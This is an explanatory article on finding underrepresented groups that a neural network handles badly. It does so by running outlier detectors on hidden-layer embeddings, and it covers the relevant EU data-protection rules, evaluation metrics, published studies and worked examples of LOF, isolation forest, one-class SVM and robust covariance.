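# Finding unlabelled minority subgroups by outlier detection on the hidden layers of neural networks

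## The problem of finding groups that nobody has labelled

Outlier detection on hidden layers is a way of auditing a neural network, a program that learns to make predictions from examples. The auditor looks for inputs that produce unusual numbers in the network's intermediate calculations, then checks whether those inputs have something in common. The auditor hopes to find groups of people, or kinds of cases, that the training data underrepresents and that the network therefore handles badly. The method is attractive because it doesn't require records of who belongs to which group.

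A developer might use CelebA, a public collection of celebrity portraits, to train a network to tell whether a person is smiling. CelebA has labels for attributes such as hair colour, glasses and smiling, but not for ethnicity. *A Survey of Identification and Mitigation of Machine Learning Algorithmic Biases* (Risser, Picard and colleagues, 2022) lists it among the well-known image collections that lack diversity. A network trained on such a collection can do well on average but poorly for kinds of people who are rare in the training set. The developer can easily measure the average error, but measuring the error for Southeast Asian faces, for example, would require knowing which faces those are.

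The difficulty for the developer depends on what other data comes with the images. If other labels correlate with the missing trait, the developer can try to estimate the trait from them. Risser and colleagues call this partial information. With scarce information, the developer has only the images and the labels the model is trained to predict, and must infer any hidden trait from the images. Hidden-layer methods mostly address this second case.

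### What a hidden layer contains

A network is a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its input numbers and applies a function to each sum, usually one that replaces negative values with zero. With that function, a layer with input x computes h = max(0, Wx + b), where W contains the weights and b contains the offsets. The first layer's input is the list of pixel intensities, and every later layer's input is the previous layer's output. The layers between the input and the final prediction are called hidden layers.

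Each number in h is an activation, and h as a whole is the image's embedding at that layer. If the layer has 512 units, the embedding is a point in 512-dimensional space. Two images whose points lie close together give the later layers similar inputs. Training adjusts W and b in small steps until the predictions match the labels. Nobody specifies what any activation should represent, so the activations come to encode whatever helped to predict smiles in the training data.

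Hidden layers are a better place to search for these groups than pixels. As Risser and colleagues point out, an image classifier does not treat men and women differently because of the brightness of one particular pixel. It picks up patterns that run across the picture, and the hidden layers represent those patterns as numbers. But in the same survey, they warn that the variable behind an unwanted bias need not be visible anywhere in the embedding space. Unless training isolates that information, it may be spread thinly over many activations.

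### Four things that are easy to confuse

Papers in this area use "minority", "bias" and "group" loosely, and an audit can go wrong just because its author misdescribes what they found.

A protected group is a set of people who share a trait that discrimination law covers. In the EU the main traits are race and ethnicity, sex and gender, religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation, nationality, and marital or family status. A protected group can be any size; women, for example, are about half the population. A minority subgroup is any small set of similar cases in the data or within one class, such as people photographed in swimming goggles, whether or not a law protects them.

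A sample is bias-conflicting only relative to a spurious correlation, which is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. In the standard example, retold by Risser and colleagues, a network trained to separate wolves from huskies reached reasonable accuracy by checking for snow in the background. A husky on snow is bias-conflicting because it breaks the correlation between snow and wolves, while a wolf on snow is bias-aligned. Finally, an auditor can define a group by the model's errors alone, in which case its members may have nothing else in common.

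The husky on snow belongs to a minority subgroup, because there are few such pictures. It is also a bias-conflicting sample, and the network misclassifies it, but it is not in a protected group. Elderly people in the smile data are in a protected group because of their age. Even if there are few of them, the network could easily classify them as accurately as everyone else, because age does little to change how a smile looks.

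*Mining the Minoria* (Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) searches raw data attributes, not hidden layers, for groups that meet two conditions. The group must be much smaller than the dataset, and the model's expected loss on the group must exceed its expected loss on the whole dataset by at least a chosen threshold τ. Because a group that meets both conditions may still not be socially valid, the paper leaves that judgement to a human expert. This caution is warranted, since one of the underrepresented and badly predicted groups that the method found in Chicago crime data was mostly white. White residents do form a protected group, because race is a protected trait, but few auditors would have started with them.

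A scoring system can also harm a protected group without a neural network or any learned bias. Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch student finance agency DUO scored students on the risk that they had improperly received a college grant. The rule used the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' address. Migration background was not an input, but the rule disadvantaged students with a non-European migration background, and nobody noticed for over ten years. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) re-audited the scores without group labels. They repeatedly split the raw tabular data into clusters and looked for one with an unusual share of high-risk scores. Students in the cluster that stood out most were more often in vocational education, lived close to their parents, and were relatively often aged 15–18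 or 25–50.

That cluster is not a protected group, but it mattered because aggregate figures from the Dutch statistics office showed that the rule affected students with a non-European background most, and the cluster's features matched that pattern. The audit measured harm by comparing how often each cluster received a high-risk score, rather than how often the score was wrong. An auditor can do this without knowing whether any grant was improper. A search for the model's errors could have missed the problem.

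### Why the labels are missing

Groups sometimes go unlabelled because labelling is expensive. Dehghankar and Asudeh note that a developer can pay crowdworkers to label images for a small set of traits chosen in advance. This requires several judgements per image across a very large collection, and the judgements may be unreliable. Risser and colleagues cite CelebA's "attractive" label as an example of subjective and socially biased labelling.

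Paying for labels does not help when nobody has thought of the group. Dehghankar and Asudeh call this an "unknown unknown" situation, in which the auditor has no group labels and does not know which groups to ask about. It is common in non-social applications, where no regulation lists the traits to check. For example, the survey by Risser and colleagues describes a bluish veil that automatic pre-processing left on some satellite images.

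The law can also prevent groups from being labelled. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Holstege and colleagues observe that this list differs from the list of traits protected by discrimination law. Age and gender are not special categories, so a company can generally record them under the ordinary rules. Political opinions and trade-union membership are special categories, but the EU's non-discrimination directives do not protect them. Ethnicity is on both lists, so auditors need to know it but may be unable to record it.

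EU law makes an exception for bias testing, which legislators widened in 2026. Article 10(5) of the AI Act of 2024 allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process special categories of data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026 and now in force, replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a. The permission now also covers deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system without having built it, as well as providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The article does not require these added groups to test for bias.

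The conditions remain strict. The organisation must protect the data with strong security and pseudonymisation, and must delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. No other party may have access to the data, which would seem to make it hard to give the labels to an outside auditor. The organisation must also show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, could not do the job effectively. It therefore becomes harder to argue that the labels are necessary as label-free audits improve.

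Article 9 of the GDPR had not changed as of early December 2026, but the European Commission has proposed a new exception to it. According to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, the proposal concerns sensitive data that ends up in AI training sets, whereas Article 4a concerns the deliberate use of such data to find bias. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), it would tolerate sensitive data only where it is left in incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, where deletion is technically impossible, keep it out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. Under the Council's version, the exception would therefore not help an auditor who wants to collect ethnicity labels. The wording may still change, since the European Parliament should settle its position in February 2027,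 according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

### The procedure in five steps

With the smile classifier as the example, a hidden-layer audit runs as follows.

1. Choose a layer. The last hidden layer is the obvious candidate, since the prediction comes straight from it, but earlier layers tend to keep more of the detail that the task does not need.
2. Extract the embeddings. The auditor runs every portrait through the trained network, leaves the weights alone, and stores the chosen layer's activations. The result is a table with one row per portrait and, in a layer of 512 units, 512 columns.
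3. Score the embeddings. An outlier detector gives each row a number for how unusual it is, for instance by how empty its surroundings are. The auditor then picks a cut-off, such as the top 5%, and flags everything above it.
4. Inspect or group the flagged portraits. Someone looks through them, or a clustering program sorts them, in search of a shared trait. Ethnicity enters the audit for the first time here, as somebody's interpretation.
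5. Act. The developer may collect more pictures of the group, give its members more weight in training, or state that the classifier is unfit for some uses.

Clustering the whole dataset at once, without first scoring points for how unusual they are, can miss small groups. When Dehghankar and Asudeh clustered data on its raw attributes, they failed to pick out underrepresented groups because these had too few members to form their own clusters. Their result does not come from hidden layers, but the difficulty with small clusters is general, which is a reason to look for unusual points first.

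### How to measure success

As an invented example, suppose a test set holds 1,000 portraits, 50 of them from the group the auditor wants to find, and the detector flags 80.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the group | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Not in the group | 50 | 900 | 950 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that belong to the group, here 30/80, or 37.5%. Recall is the share of the group that the detector flags, here 30/50, or 60%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.46. F1 is high only when both precision and recall are high. Accuracy is useless for this purpose because a detector that flagged nobody would be right about 950 of the 1,000 portraits, while this detector is right about 930.

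Studies of discrimination often report a flag rate, the share of a group that the detector flags. For the group in the table, the flag rate equals recall, 60%. For everyone else it is 50/950, or 5.3%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a disparate impact ratio of about 11.

All of these figures depend on the cut-off, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. The curve plots recall against the share of non-members flagged as the cut-off moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly drawn member of the group has a higher outlier score than a randomly drawn non-member, counting ties as half. Random scores would give 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

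AUROC can make a detector look better than it is when the group is very small. If the group had 10 members instead of 50 and the two flag rates in the table stayed the same, the detector would flag 6 members and about 52 others, so precision would drop to roughly 10%. AUROC would not change, because it doesn't depend on the group's size.

All these measures require group labels, which the method is meant to work without. Researchers therefore test on labelled datasets, hiding the labels from the detector and using them only to score its results. A good result is evidence about other groups and datasets only to the extent that they resemble those tested.

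### The assumptions in the chain

The procedure can find a group of people whom a network harms only if the group is rare in the data, its rarity pushes its embeddings away from the rest, and the cases with outlying embeddings are the ones harmed.

Whether a group is rare depends on the dataset, and protected groups often are not, such as women in CelebA. A group can also be harmed without being rare. The Dutch rule used no training data, so it would have disadvantaged the same students however many of them there were.

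Whether a rare group's embeddings are outliers depends on what the network learned. If ethnicity does not help the network predict smiles, the layer may place a rare ethnic group's faces among everyone else's. A rare group may also form a tight cluster away from the other embeddings, and some detectors will then score its members as ordinary because they have close neighbours.

Even where rare groups do lie far out, an outlying point need not belong to one, and the auditor has to work back from the points to the group. In the table, the detector flags most of the group, but most of the cases it flags are something else. In a collection of portraits, these might be blurred pictures, odd camera angles, hats, or smiles that somebody labelled wrongly. Some of these will produce errors and some will not. An outlier score cannot separate them, so the auditor still has to check whether the network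 does worse on the flagged cases, and for whom.

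## Where a network places the members of a rare group

The position of a rare group's embeddings is a by-product of training the network to predict the labels. An outlier detector can sometimes find the group from that position, but often misses it.

### How training moves embeddings

In the smile classifier, the last hidden layer turns a portrait into a list of numbers, the embedding h. The network computes one score for "smiling", w_smile · h + b_smile, and one for "not smiling", w_not · h + b_not. The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding the results. The network then converts the scores into two probabilities that sum to 1. The loss for that portrait is −log p, where p is the probability assigned to the correct answer, so the loss is near zero when p is near 1.

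Training lowers the loss in small steps. For a smiling portrait, the loss falls fastest if the embedding shifts by a small multiple of

(1 − p)(w_smile − w_not).

Because an embedding is computed from the image, training can move it only by changing the weights of the earlier layers, and it moves roughly in the direction the formula gives. That direction is the same for every smiling portrait, whoever is in it, and only the factor 1 − p differs. In a layer with 512 units, the formula gives no movement along the other 511 dimensions, so a group's position there depends on whatever features the earlier layers happen to compute.

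The network applies the same weights to every portrait, so a group's size affects how much it influences those weights. Suppose 950 of 1,000 training portraits show majority faces and 50 show minority faces, and p starts at 0.5 for all of them. The factors 1 − p then add up to 475 for the majority and 25 for the minority. Early training therefore builds features that work on majority faces, and where the network places minority faces depends on how well those features work on them too.

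### Four possible placements

If the features transfer poorly to the group, they may respond weakly or erratically to its faces. The group's members are then scattered at the edge of their class, far from most other points and from each other.

The members may instead share a feature that strongly activates units whose activation is near zero for most portraits. Swimming goggles could have this effect. The group then forms its own tight cluster, perhaps far from the other portraits.

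If the trait has no bearing on the features, the group's members are mixed in with the majority. This can be a good sign, since the network may be treating them like everyone else. But it can also mean that the layer lacks a distinction needed to make correct predictions for the group.

Finally, the members may share a feature with another class. The husky on snow, for example, would lie close to the wolves.

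The subgroups a detector can find depend partly on whether the auditor scores the whole dataset at once or each class separately. The auditor can always score each class separately, because this requires only the labels that the network was trained to predict.

| Where the group is | Scoring the whole dataset | Scoring each class separately |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at the edge of its class | Usually flagged | Usually flagged |
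| In a tight cluster of its own | Depends on the detector | Depends on the detector |
| Mixed in with the majority | Missed | Missed |
| Close to another class | Usually missed | Often flagged |

A husky on snow has many close neighbours if the dataset includes wolves, but it may look very unusual when compared only with other huskies. If the members of a rare group form a tight cluster, finding them depends on whether the detector compares them with points outside the cluster, since members can make one another look normal, an effect called masking.

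A real group can occupy several of these places. Some of its members may be hard to distinguish from the majority while others lie near the wrong class, so an auditor who finds a few outliers hasn't necessarily found the members the network harms.

### Weaker activations for poorly represented faces

In *InsideBias* (2020), Serna, Peña and colleagues made an early attempt to observe underrepresentation inside a network. They trained gender classifiers on 18,000 portraits from DiveFace, which sorts people into three very broad groups by ancestry: East Asian (A), sub-Saharan African and South Asian (B), and European (C). For each of two network designs, VGG and ResNet, they trained three skewed models and one balanced model. For each skewed model, a different group supplied 90% of the training portraits and the other two supplied 5% each. The balanced model used 6,000 portraits from each group.

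Both designs use filters, each of which looks for one pattern at every position in the image. The filter's output is a grid of activations, one per position. Serna and colleagues averaged each grid and took the largest average in the layer:

λ = max over filters of (mean activation of the filter)

They computed λ for each group k and divided the lowest value by the highest:

activation ratio = min over k of λ_k / max over k of λ_k

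A ratio near 1 means the layer responds about equally strongly to all groups. In the last convolutional layer, the balanced models had ratios of 0.93 and 0.99. The six skewed models had ratios between 0.69 and 0.90, and in each of them the group with the most training portraits produced the strongest activation. These figures come from only 15 test portraits. Every model classified all 15 correctly with at least 99.9% confidence, so the predictions did not reveal the differences in activation.

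However, the group with the weakest activation was not always the one the model classified least accurately. In the VGG model trained mostly on group A, λ was 2.90 for group A, 2.89 for group B and 2.41 for group C. On the full test set of 18,000 portraits, this model was least accurate for group B, at 94.2%, although group B activated the layer almost as strongly as group A. Accuracy was slightly higher for group C, at 94.7%, despite its weaker activation.

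It's also unclear whether the poorly represented faces would have been outliers. The networks replace negative activations with zero, so weaker activations tend to put an embedding closer to the origin, where every activation is zero. But λ summarizes a whole group, whereas a detector scores individuals, and two groups can have different averages even when their members overlap almost completely.

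Six years later, Serna, Morales and Fierrez (2026), in *Unraveling Machine Behavior by Multi-Level Bias Analysis and Detection*, added a test that is closer to outlier detection. Their SpaceBias method describes the surroundings of points in the latent space just before the final classification layer, using what they call neighbour-probability distributions. It then compares the distributions of different groups with the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

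D = max over x of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

If 70% of one group's values lie below some x, but only 40% of another group's do, then D is at least 0.3. The same study extends InsideBias by replacing the ratio with a statistical test of whether one group's activations tend to be lower than another's.

The researchers trained and evaluated more than 127,000 models on DiveFace and handwritten digits whose colours they had skewed to varying degrees. As the training data approached balance, the internal differences between groups shrank smoothly, and so did the methods' ability to detect bias. An auditor can therefore expect a moderately underrepresented group to differ only slightly from other groups inside the network.

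The activation ratio and SpaceBias both need group labels because they compare one group's numbers with another's. An auditor without labels has only the pooled numbers. The two studies are evidence that underrepresentation can change a hidden layer, but they don't provide a way to find an unknown group there.

### Rare cases close to another class

Many developers now take their embeddings from a large pretrained model such as CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. They keep its weights frozen and train only a small classifier on top, so an image's embedding doesn't depend on the developer's dataset. The rarity of the image's group in that dataset affects only how many neighbours the image has.

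*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues, 2026) examined frozen CLIP embeddings of UrbanCars, a dataset for telling city cars from country cars. The label depends only on the car, but the dataset's makers built in two spurious correlations, one with the background and one with a nearby object. City cars usually appear against a city background and next to a city object such as a fire hydrant, and country cars in the countryside and next to a rural object such as a cow.

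In 18.1% of all 16 million pairs of one city car and one country car, the two images shared a background type, an object type or both. This is the share expected if each correlation held for 95% of the images in a class. Two cars from different classes share a background type only when exactly one of them breaks the pattern, which has a probability of 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%. The probability is the same for the object type, so the chance of sharing at least one is 1 − 0.905², or 18.1%.

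They then kept only the pairs whose embeddings were most similar, which left 986. Of these, 94.8% shared a background, an object or both, and almost half shared both.

For a single spurious correlation, every such pair consists of one bias-aligned and one bias-conflicting image. For instance, a country car photographed in a city lies close to the thousands of city cars photographed in a city. The image is unusual for a country car, but it has many neighbours in the embedding space.

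Average cosine similarities also show that CLIP's embeddings depend about as much on the background as on the type of car. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Two images with the same type of car and the same kind of background had an average similarity of 0.630. The average was 0.589 when only the background differed and 0.584 when only the type of car differed.

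Mertia and colleagues also measured positions along the line from the centre of one class to the centre of the other. The average bias-conflicting image lay 47% of the way towards the wrong class. The region between the centres is not empty, because the classes overlap considerably, with 12.7% of cross-class pairs more similar than the average same-class pair. They did not run an outlier detector, but one that scored the whole dataset would probably give many of the bias-conflicting images ordinary scores.

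An ordinary linear classifier on the frozen embeddings was nevertheless right only 38.7% of the time in the worst group, where both correlations failed, compared with 81.2% overall. Learning a linear transformation that pushed apart similar pairs from different classes and pulled together dissimilar pairs from the same class moved bias-conflicting images from 47% to 11% of the way towards the wrong class. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 81.2%, which is good evidence that the images' position was causing the errors.

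This method needs class labels but no group labels, so it suits an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. But the 94.8% is a form of precision and doesn't measure how many of the bias-conflicting images appear in the 986 pairs. An auditor also can't tell from a pair alone which of its two members breaks the pattern. The analysis concerned backgrounds and objects, not traits of people.

The outcome depends heavily on the pretrained model. In single runs without any correction, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 62.9% with embeddings from SigLIP, another image-and-text model, and 80.7% with embeddings from DINOv3, which learned from images alone. The same rare cars can be badly placed in one model's embedding space and fairly well placed in another's.

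A further result from Mertia and colleagues shows that the harm to a group can change while its members' positions stay the same. They trained an ordinary linear classifier on frozen CLIP embeddings of BFFHQ, a collection of faces for classifying age in which a demographic trait is spuriously correlated with the label. Worst-group accuracy was 78.0% when 0.5% of the training faces broke the correlation, and 92.0% when 5% did. CLIP was the same in both cases, so each test face had the same embedding and only the classifier differed. An outlier score computed for a test face from a fixed reference set would also have been the same, and so would not have reflected the difference in harm.

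### Crowding in face embeddings

A network may also place a minority's faces too close together. Face recognition systems decide whether two pictures show the same person by measuring the distance between their embeddings. A network trained on few faces from one ethnic group may not have learned which features distinguish its members. Their embeddings could then fall within a small region, and the system would confuse them with each other. A detector that looks for isolated points would give these faces especially low outlier scores.

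The evidence for crowding is incomplete. Dullerud, Roth and colleagues (2022), in *Is Fairness Only Metric Deep?*, studied deep metric learning, the kind of training that many face recognition systems use. It trains the embedding directly instead of going through a classifier's scores. A typical loss takes an anchor image a, another image p of the same person and an image n of someone else, and computes

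max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + margin),

where d is the distance between two embeddings. The loss is zero once the other person is further away than the same person by at least the margin.

The researchers estimated skin tone in CelebA images from the pixels, using a six-point scale, and checked how often a face's nearest neighbour showed the same person. With one standard training method, this happened 12.2 percentage points less often for darker-skinned people than for lighter-skinned ones. Excluding the darkest category, which made up less than 1% of the images, reduced the gap to 0.5 points.

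Crowding would produce such a gap, but so would placing pictures of the same person too far apart. The study's measure of uniformity is more relevant, because it describes how evenly a group's embeddings are spread across the available directions. On CelebA, the difference in uniformity between darker and lighter skin tones was small, and its sign changed when Dullerud and colleagues left out the darkest category. Uniformity is also not a measure of distance. The study therefore does not establish that darker-skinned faces lie closer together.

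On LFW, another face collection, white people had the worst results of the four racial groups the researchers compared, even though they made up about 86% of the training images.

Faces differ in many ways besides how often they appear, so an experiment with bird photographs is better evidence about rarity itself. Dullerud and colleagues removed 90% of the training images for 50 randomly chosen species, and repeated this for ten random choices. In the balanced control, an image's nearest neighbour belonged to the right species about equally often for the chosen species and the others, with a gap of 1.7 points. After the removal, the gap was 21.2 points. Members of the rare species more often had a nearest neighbour of the wrong species, which fits scattering or a position close to another class rather than neat clusters of their own.

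The researchers froze the embeddings and trained a new classifier on them with balanced data, but it was still about 13 points less accurate for the rare species. In the balanced control, the gap was about one point.

### A trait can be recoverable without producing outliers

A researcher with group labels can often recover a trait from embeddings very accurately. In *Bounded Degradation in Latent Representation Under Bias Subspace Removal*, Amin, Nemeth and Jesser took embeddings of job biographies and subtracted one gender's average from the other's to get a single direction. A biography's position along that direction could correlate with gender at more than 0.95.

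An outlier detector can miss a rare group even when the group's trait is encoded this clearly. Without labels, the detector has to include every direction, and the one that matters can be lost among hundreds of others.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an embedding has 768 independent directions, each with a variance of 1, and one of them correlates at r = 0.95 with membership of a group that makes up a share q = 0.05 of the data. The distance between the average member and the average non-member along that direction follows from the definition of correlation:

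r / √(q(1 − q)) = 0.95 / √(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 4.4

Within each group, the standard deviation along this direction is only √(1 − 0.95²), or about 0.3. Anyone who knew the direction could separate the two groups almost perfectly.

If the auditor doesn't know the direction, they can score each point by its squared distance from the centre of the data. The average score is 768. The trait raises a member's expected score by about 17, but the other 767 directions give individual scores a standard deviation of about 39. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the AUROC is about 0.62, not much better than chance. The number would differ in a real embedding, where the variance is less evenly spread, but the other directions would still add variation that an auditor who knew the trait's direction could avoid.

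A study of survey data was more encouraging for outlier detection. *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (Bingham, Arussy and Aran, 2026) used a self-organising map, a grid of prototype records that gradually adjusts to resemble the data, and calculated each person's distance to the most similar prototype. This distance is close to an outlier score, because it is large when no prototype fits the person well.

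The method was applied to answers to 22 questions about ethics and morals from the World Values Survey, without the respondents' ages. In five countries, the distance had a rank correlation with age of between 0.52 and 0.85. On US census data, the correlation was 0.83. An unsupervised score of how badly someone fits the data can therefore correlate with a protected trait that was left out of the input.

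The correlation of 0.85 for Canada is surprisingly high. No single survey question there correlated with age at more than 0.35, and Bingham and colleagues got at most 0.44 when they fitted regressions to the actual ages using other embeddings of the same answers. It would be worth having another team try to replicate the result. The data was also raw and tabular, not the hidden layer of a classifier, and a correlation across all ages is different from finding a small group.

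### Choosing a layer

The formula for the embedding's shift applies most directly to the last hidden layer. There, training pulls members of the same class together, which can remove traits that don't help predict the label. Earlier layers keep more of these traits, but also more detail that is irrelevant to the auditor.

In *InsideBias*, gender classifiers trained on skewed data showed the largest activation differences between well and poorly represented groups in their last layers. In the first layers, which respond to simple properties such as texture and colour, group B had weaker activations than the other groups, even in models trained mostly on group B. This weakness had little to do with the group's number of training portraits, and strong activation in the later layers compensated for it. An auditor who looked only at an early layer could have mistaken a difference in appearance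 for underrepresentation.

Metric-learning systems usually scale every embedding to length 1, as Mertia and colleagues did with their CLIP embeddings. This removes any overall difference in activation strength, so if a group stands out mainly because its activations are weak, the auditor needs to extract them before scaling.

Developers can also alter a layer deliberately. PARADE, a method proposed by Dullerud and colleagues, trains two output layers on top of the same network. One groups images by class and the other by a sensitive trait, while an extra loss term reduces the correlation between the two. The developer discards the trait layer after training. In the bird experiment, the trait layer grouped birds by plumage colour, while the class layer separated birds of the same colour by species, so the same photograph had very different neighbours in the two layers.

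On CelebA, PARADE reduced the skin-tone gap in nearest neighbours from 12.2 to 8.5 points. But the accuracy gap of a classifier trained on the embeddings grew from 8.2 to 13.1 points, mainly because of the darkest category. Dullerud and colleagues think the network had too few of these faces to learn other similarities between them once it could no longer rely on skin tone. Weakening a trait in the embeddings can therefore make a group harder to find and also worsen the predictions for its members.

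### Long training and memorisation

The length of training also matters. In the invented training set of 1,000 portraits, after some training, p might have reached 0.99 for each of the 950 majority portraits but still be 0.5 for each of the 50 minority portraits. The factors 1 − p then add up to 9.5 for the majority and 25 for the minority, so the minority portraits have the larger influence on the weights.

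The network may then learn features that work for the minority in general. But with so few examples and so many weights, it can also memorise them, using an accidental detail such as an earring or a patch of background to classify each portrait correctly. Either way, the loss falls and the embeddings of these 50 portraits move towards the rest of their class.

If the network has memorised the rare group's training portraits, an audit of the training set can miss the group because its members' embeddings no longer look unusual. New portraits of the same kind of people lack the accidental details that the network memorised, so they may still land at the edge of the class or close to the wrong class. It is therefore safer to audit portraits that the network did not train on, or to compare the final embeddings with those from an earlier stage of training. Some methods instead train a second,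 deliberately biased model that is slower to fit the rare cases.

Frozen embeddings avoid part of this problem because the pretrained model's weights are not trained on the developer's labels. Any memorisation happens in the small classifier on top and does not change the embeddings that the auditor examines.

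## How outlier detectors score a hidden-layer embedding

Four outlier detectors are especially common for scoring a table of embeddings: the local outlier factor, isolation forest, the one-class support vector machine and robust covariance. Each uses a different definition of an outlier, so they can flag different portraits in the same layer.

If a layer had only one unit, and its activations for five portraits were 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, the portrait at 10 would be the obvious outlier.

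### Local outlier factor

The simplest outlier score is a point's distance to its nearest neighbours, but this fails when some regions of the data are denser than others. *LOF* (Breunig et al., 2000), which introduced the local outlier factor, gives the example of a loose cluster of 400 points, a tight cluster of 100, and two stray points. One stray point lies just outside the tight cluster, closer to it than neighbours in the loose cluster usually are to each other, so any distance threshold low enough to flag this point would also flag the loose cluster. The same can happen in a classifier's embeddings if smiling portraits lie close together and the others are more spread out.

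LOF avoids the problem by comparing the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. After the auditor chooses the number of neighbours, k, the computation has four steps.

1. The k-distance of a point p is the distance from p to its k-th nearest neighbour. The neighbours of p are all the points within that distance, so ties can produce more than k of them.
2. The reachability distance from p to a neighbour o is max(k-distance(o), d(p, o)), where d is the ordinary distance. Using the larger of the two stops very small distances from making the score erratic.
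3. The local reachability density of p, lrd(p), is 1 divided by the average reachability distance from p to its neighbours.
4. LOF(p) is the average of lrd(o) / lrd(p) over the neighbours o.

With k = 2, the five portraits get these values:

| Point | Neighbours | k-distance | Reachability distances | Density | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2 | 2 | 1, 2 | 0.667 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0, 2 | 1 | 2, 1 | 0.667 | 1.0 |
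| 2 | 1, 3 | 1 | 1, 2 | 0.667 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2, 1 | 2 | 1, 2 | 0.667 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 3, 2 | 8 | 7, 8 | 0.133 | 5.0 |

The portrait at 10 has an average reachability distance of 7.5, so its density is 1/7.5. Its two neighbours each have a density of 1/1.5, five times as high, so the portrait's LOF score is 5. A score near 1 means a point's surroundings are about as dense as those of its neighbours, and Breunig and colleagues proved that points deep inside an even cluster always score close to 1. Since LOF is a ratio, multiplying every activation by 100 would leave all five scores unchanged.

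The formula breaks down if the dataset contains k or more exact copies of a point, because the reachability distances are then zero and the density is infinite. Breunig and colleagues suggest counting only neighbours at distinct positions. An auditor of a photo collection can also remove duplicate pictures first.

### Isolation forest

Isolation forest doesn't measure distances or densities. Liu, Ting and Zhou, who published it in 2008, reasoned that a few very different points should be easy to separate from the rest with random cuts. In his lecture *Anomaly Detection Isolation Forest*, Hîji presents the algorithm with its usual settings:

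1. Draw a random subsample of 256 embeddings.
2. Pick one unit at random, then a random cut-off between that unit's lowest and highest activation in the subsample. Embeddings below the cut-off go to one side and the rest to the other.
3. Cut each side again in the same way. Stop when an embedding is alone, when all those left together are identical, or after eight cuts in a row.
4. Repeat with new subsamples until there are 100 of these trees.
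5. Send every portrait down every tree and average the number of cuts it passes through, E(h).

If a portrait is still grouped with others after the maximum of eight cuts, the algorithm adds an estimate of how many more cuts would have been needed to separate it.

For the five portraits on the line, the first cut falls between 0 and 10. It has a 70% chance of landing between 3 and 10, which isolates the outlier at 10 immediately. If the trees use all five points and have no limit on cuts, isolating that outlier takes 1.3 cuts on average, compared with 3.4 for the portrait at 2.

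Path lengths grow with the size of the subsample, so the score divides by the average path length c(n) in a random tree of n points:

s = 2^(−E(h)/c(n)), with c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

H(i) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i, which is roughly ln(i) + 0.577. With five points, c(n) is 2.57, so the portrait at 10 scores about 0.70 and the one at 2 about 0.40. With 256 points, c(n) is about 10.24, so a portrait that takes four cuts on average to isolate scores 2^(−4/10.24), or about 0.76. A portrait at the average depth scores exactly 0.5.

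### One-class SVM and robust covariance

The one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the data. Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, developed it from the ordinary support vector machine, a classifier that needs labels. Their method solves the following problem for n embeddings x₁, …, xₙ:

minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) Σ ξᵢ, subject to w · φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

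Here φ maps each embedding into a space where a flat boundary can correspond to a curved one around the original data. The direction w and the offset ρ define the boundary, and ξᵢ measures how far point i falls on the wrong side. In practice nobody computes φ. The solution needs only a similarity function between pairs of points, usually K(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), and has the form

f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(xᵢ, x) − ρ.

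The optimisation sets the weights αᵢ, many of them to zero. A portrait with a negative f(x) lies outside the boundary, so −f(x) can serve as its outlier score. The auditor chooses ν, a number between 0 and 1, in advance. At most a share ν of the training points lie outside the boundary, and at least a share ν receive non-zero weights. With 1,000 training portraits and ν = 0.05, at most 50 lie outside.

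Robust covariance assumes that the data forms a single cloud shaped like an ellipse. It scores each point by its Mahalanobis distance from the centre μ:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each unit and the covariance of each pair of units. In one dimension, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. In more dimensions, it also takes correlations into account. Suppose two units have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A portrait with activations 2 and 2 fits this correlation and has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1. A portrait at 2 and −2 has the same Euclidean distance from the centre, and neither value is unusual by itself, but its Mahalanobis distance is 8.9.

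Outliers can distort μ and Σ enough to make their own distances small. The five activations have a mean of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 4.0, so the portrait at 10 is only 1.7 standard deviations from the mean. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD), which *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (2017) reviews, reduces this distortion by estimating μ and Σ from the h points whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, a measure of the volume they occupy. According to *SPINEX* (2024), h is typically about 75% of the points. Four of the five portraits is close to that share, and the most compact four have activations of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Their mean is 1.5 and their standard deviation is 1.3, which gives the portrait at 10 a distance of 6.6.

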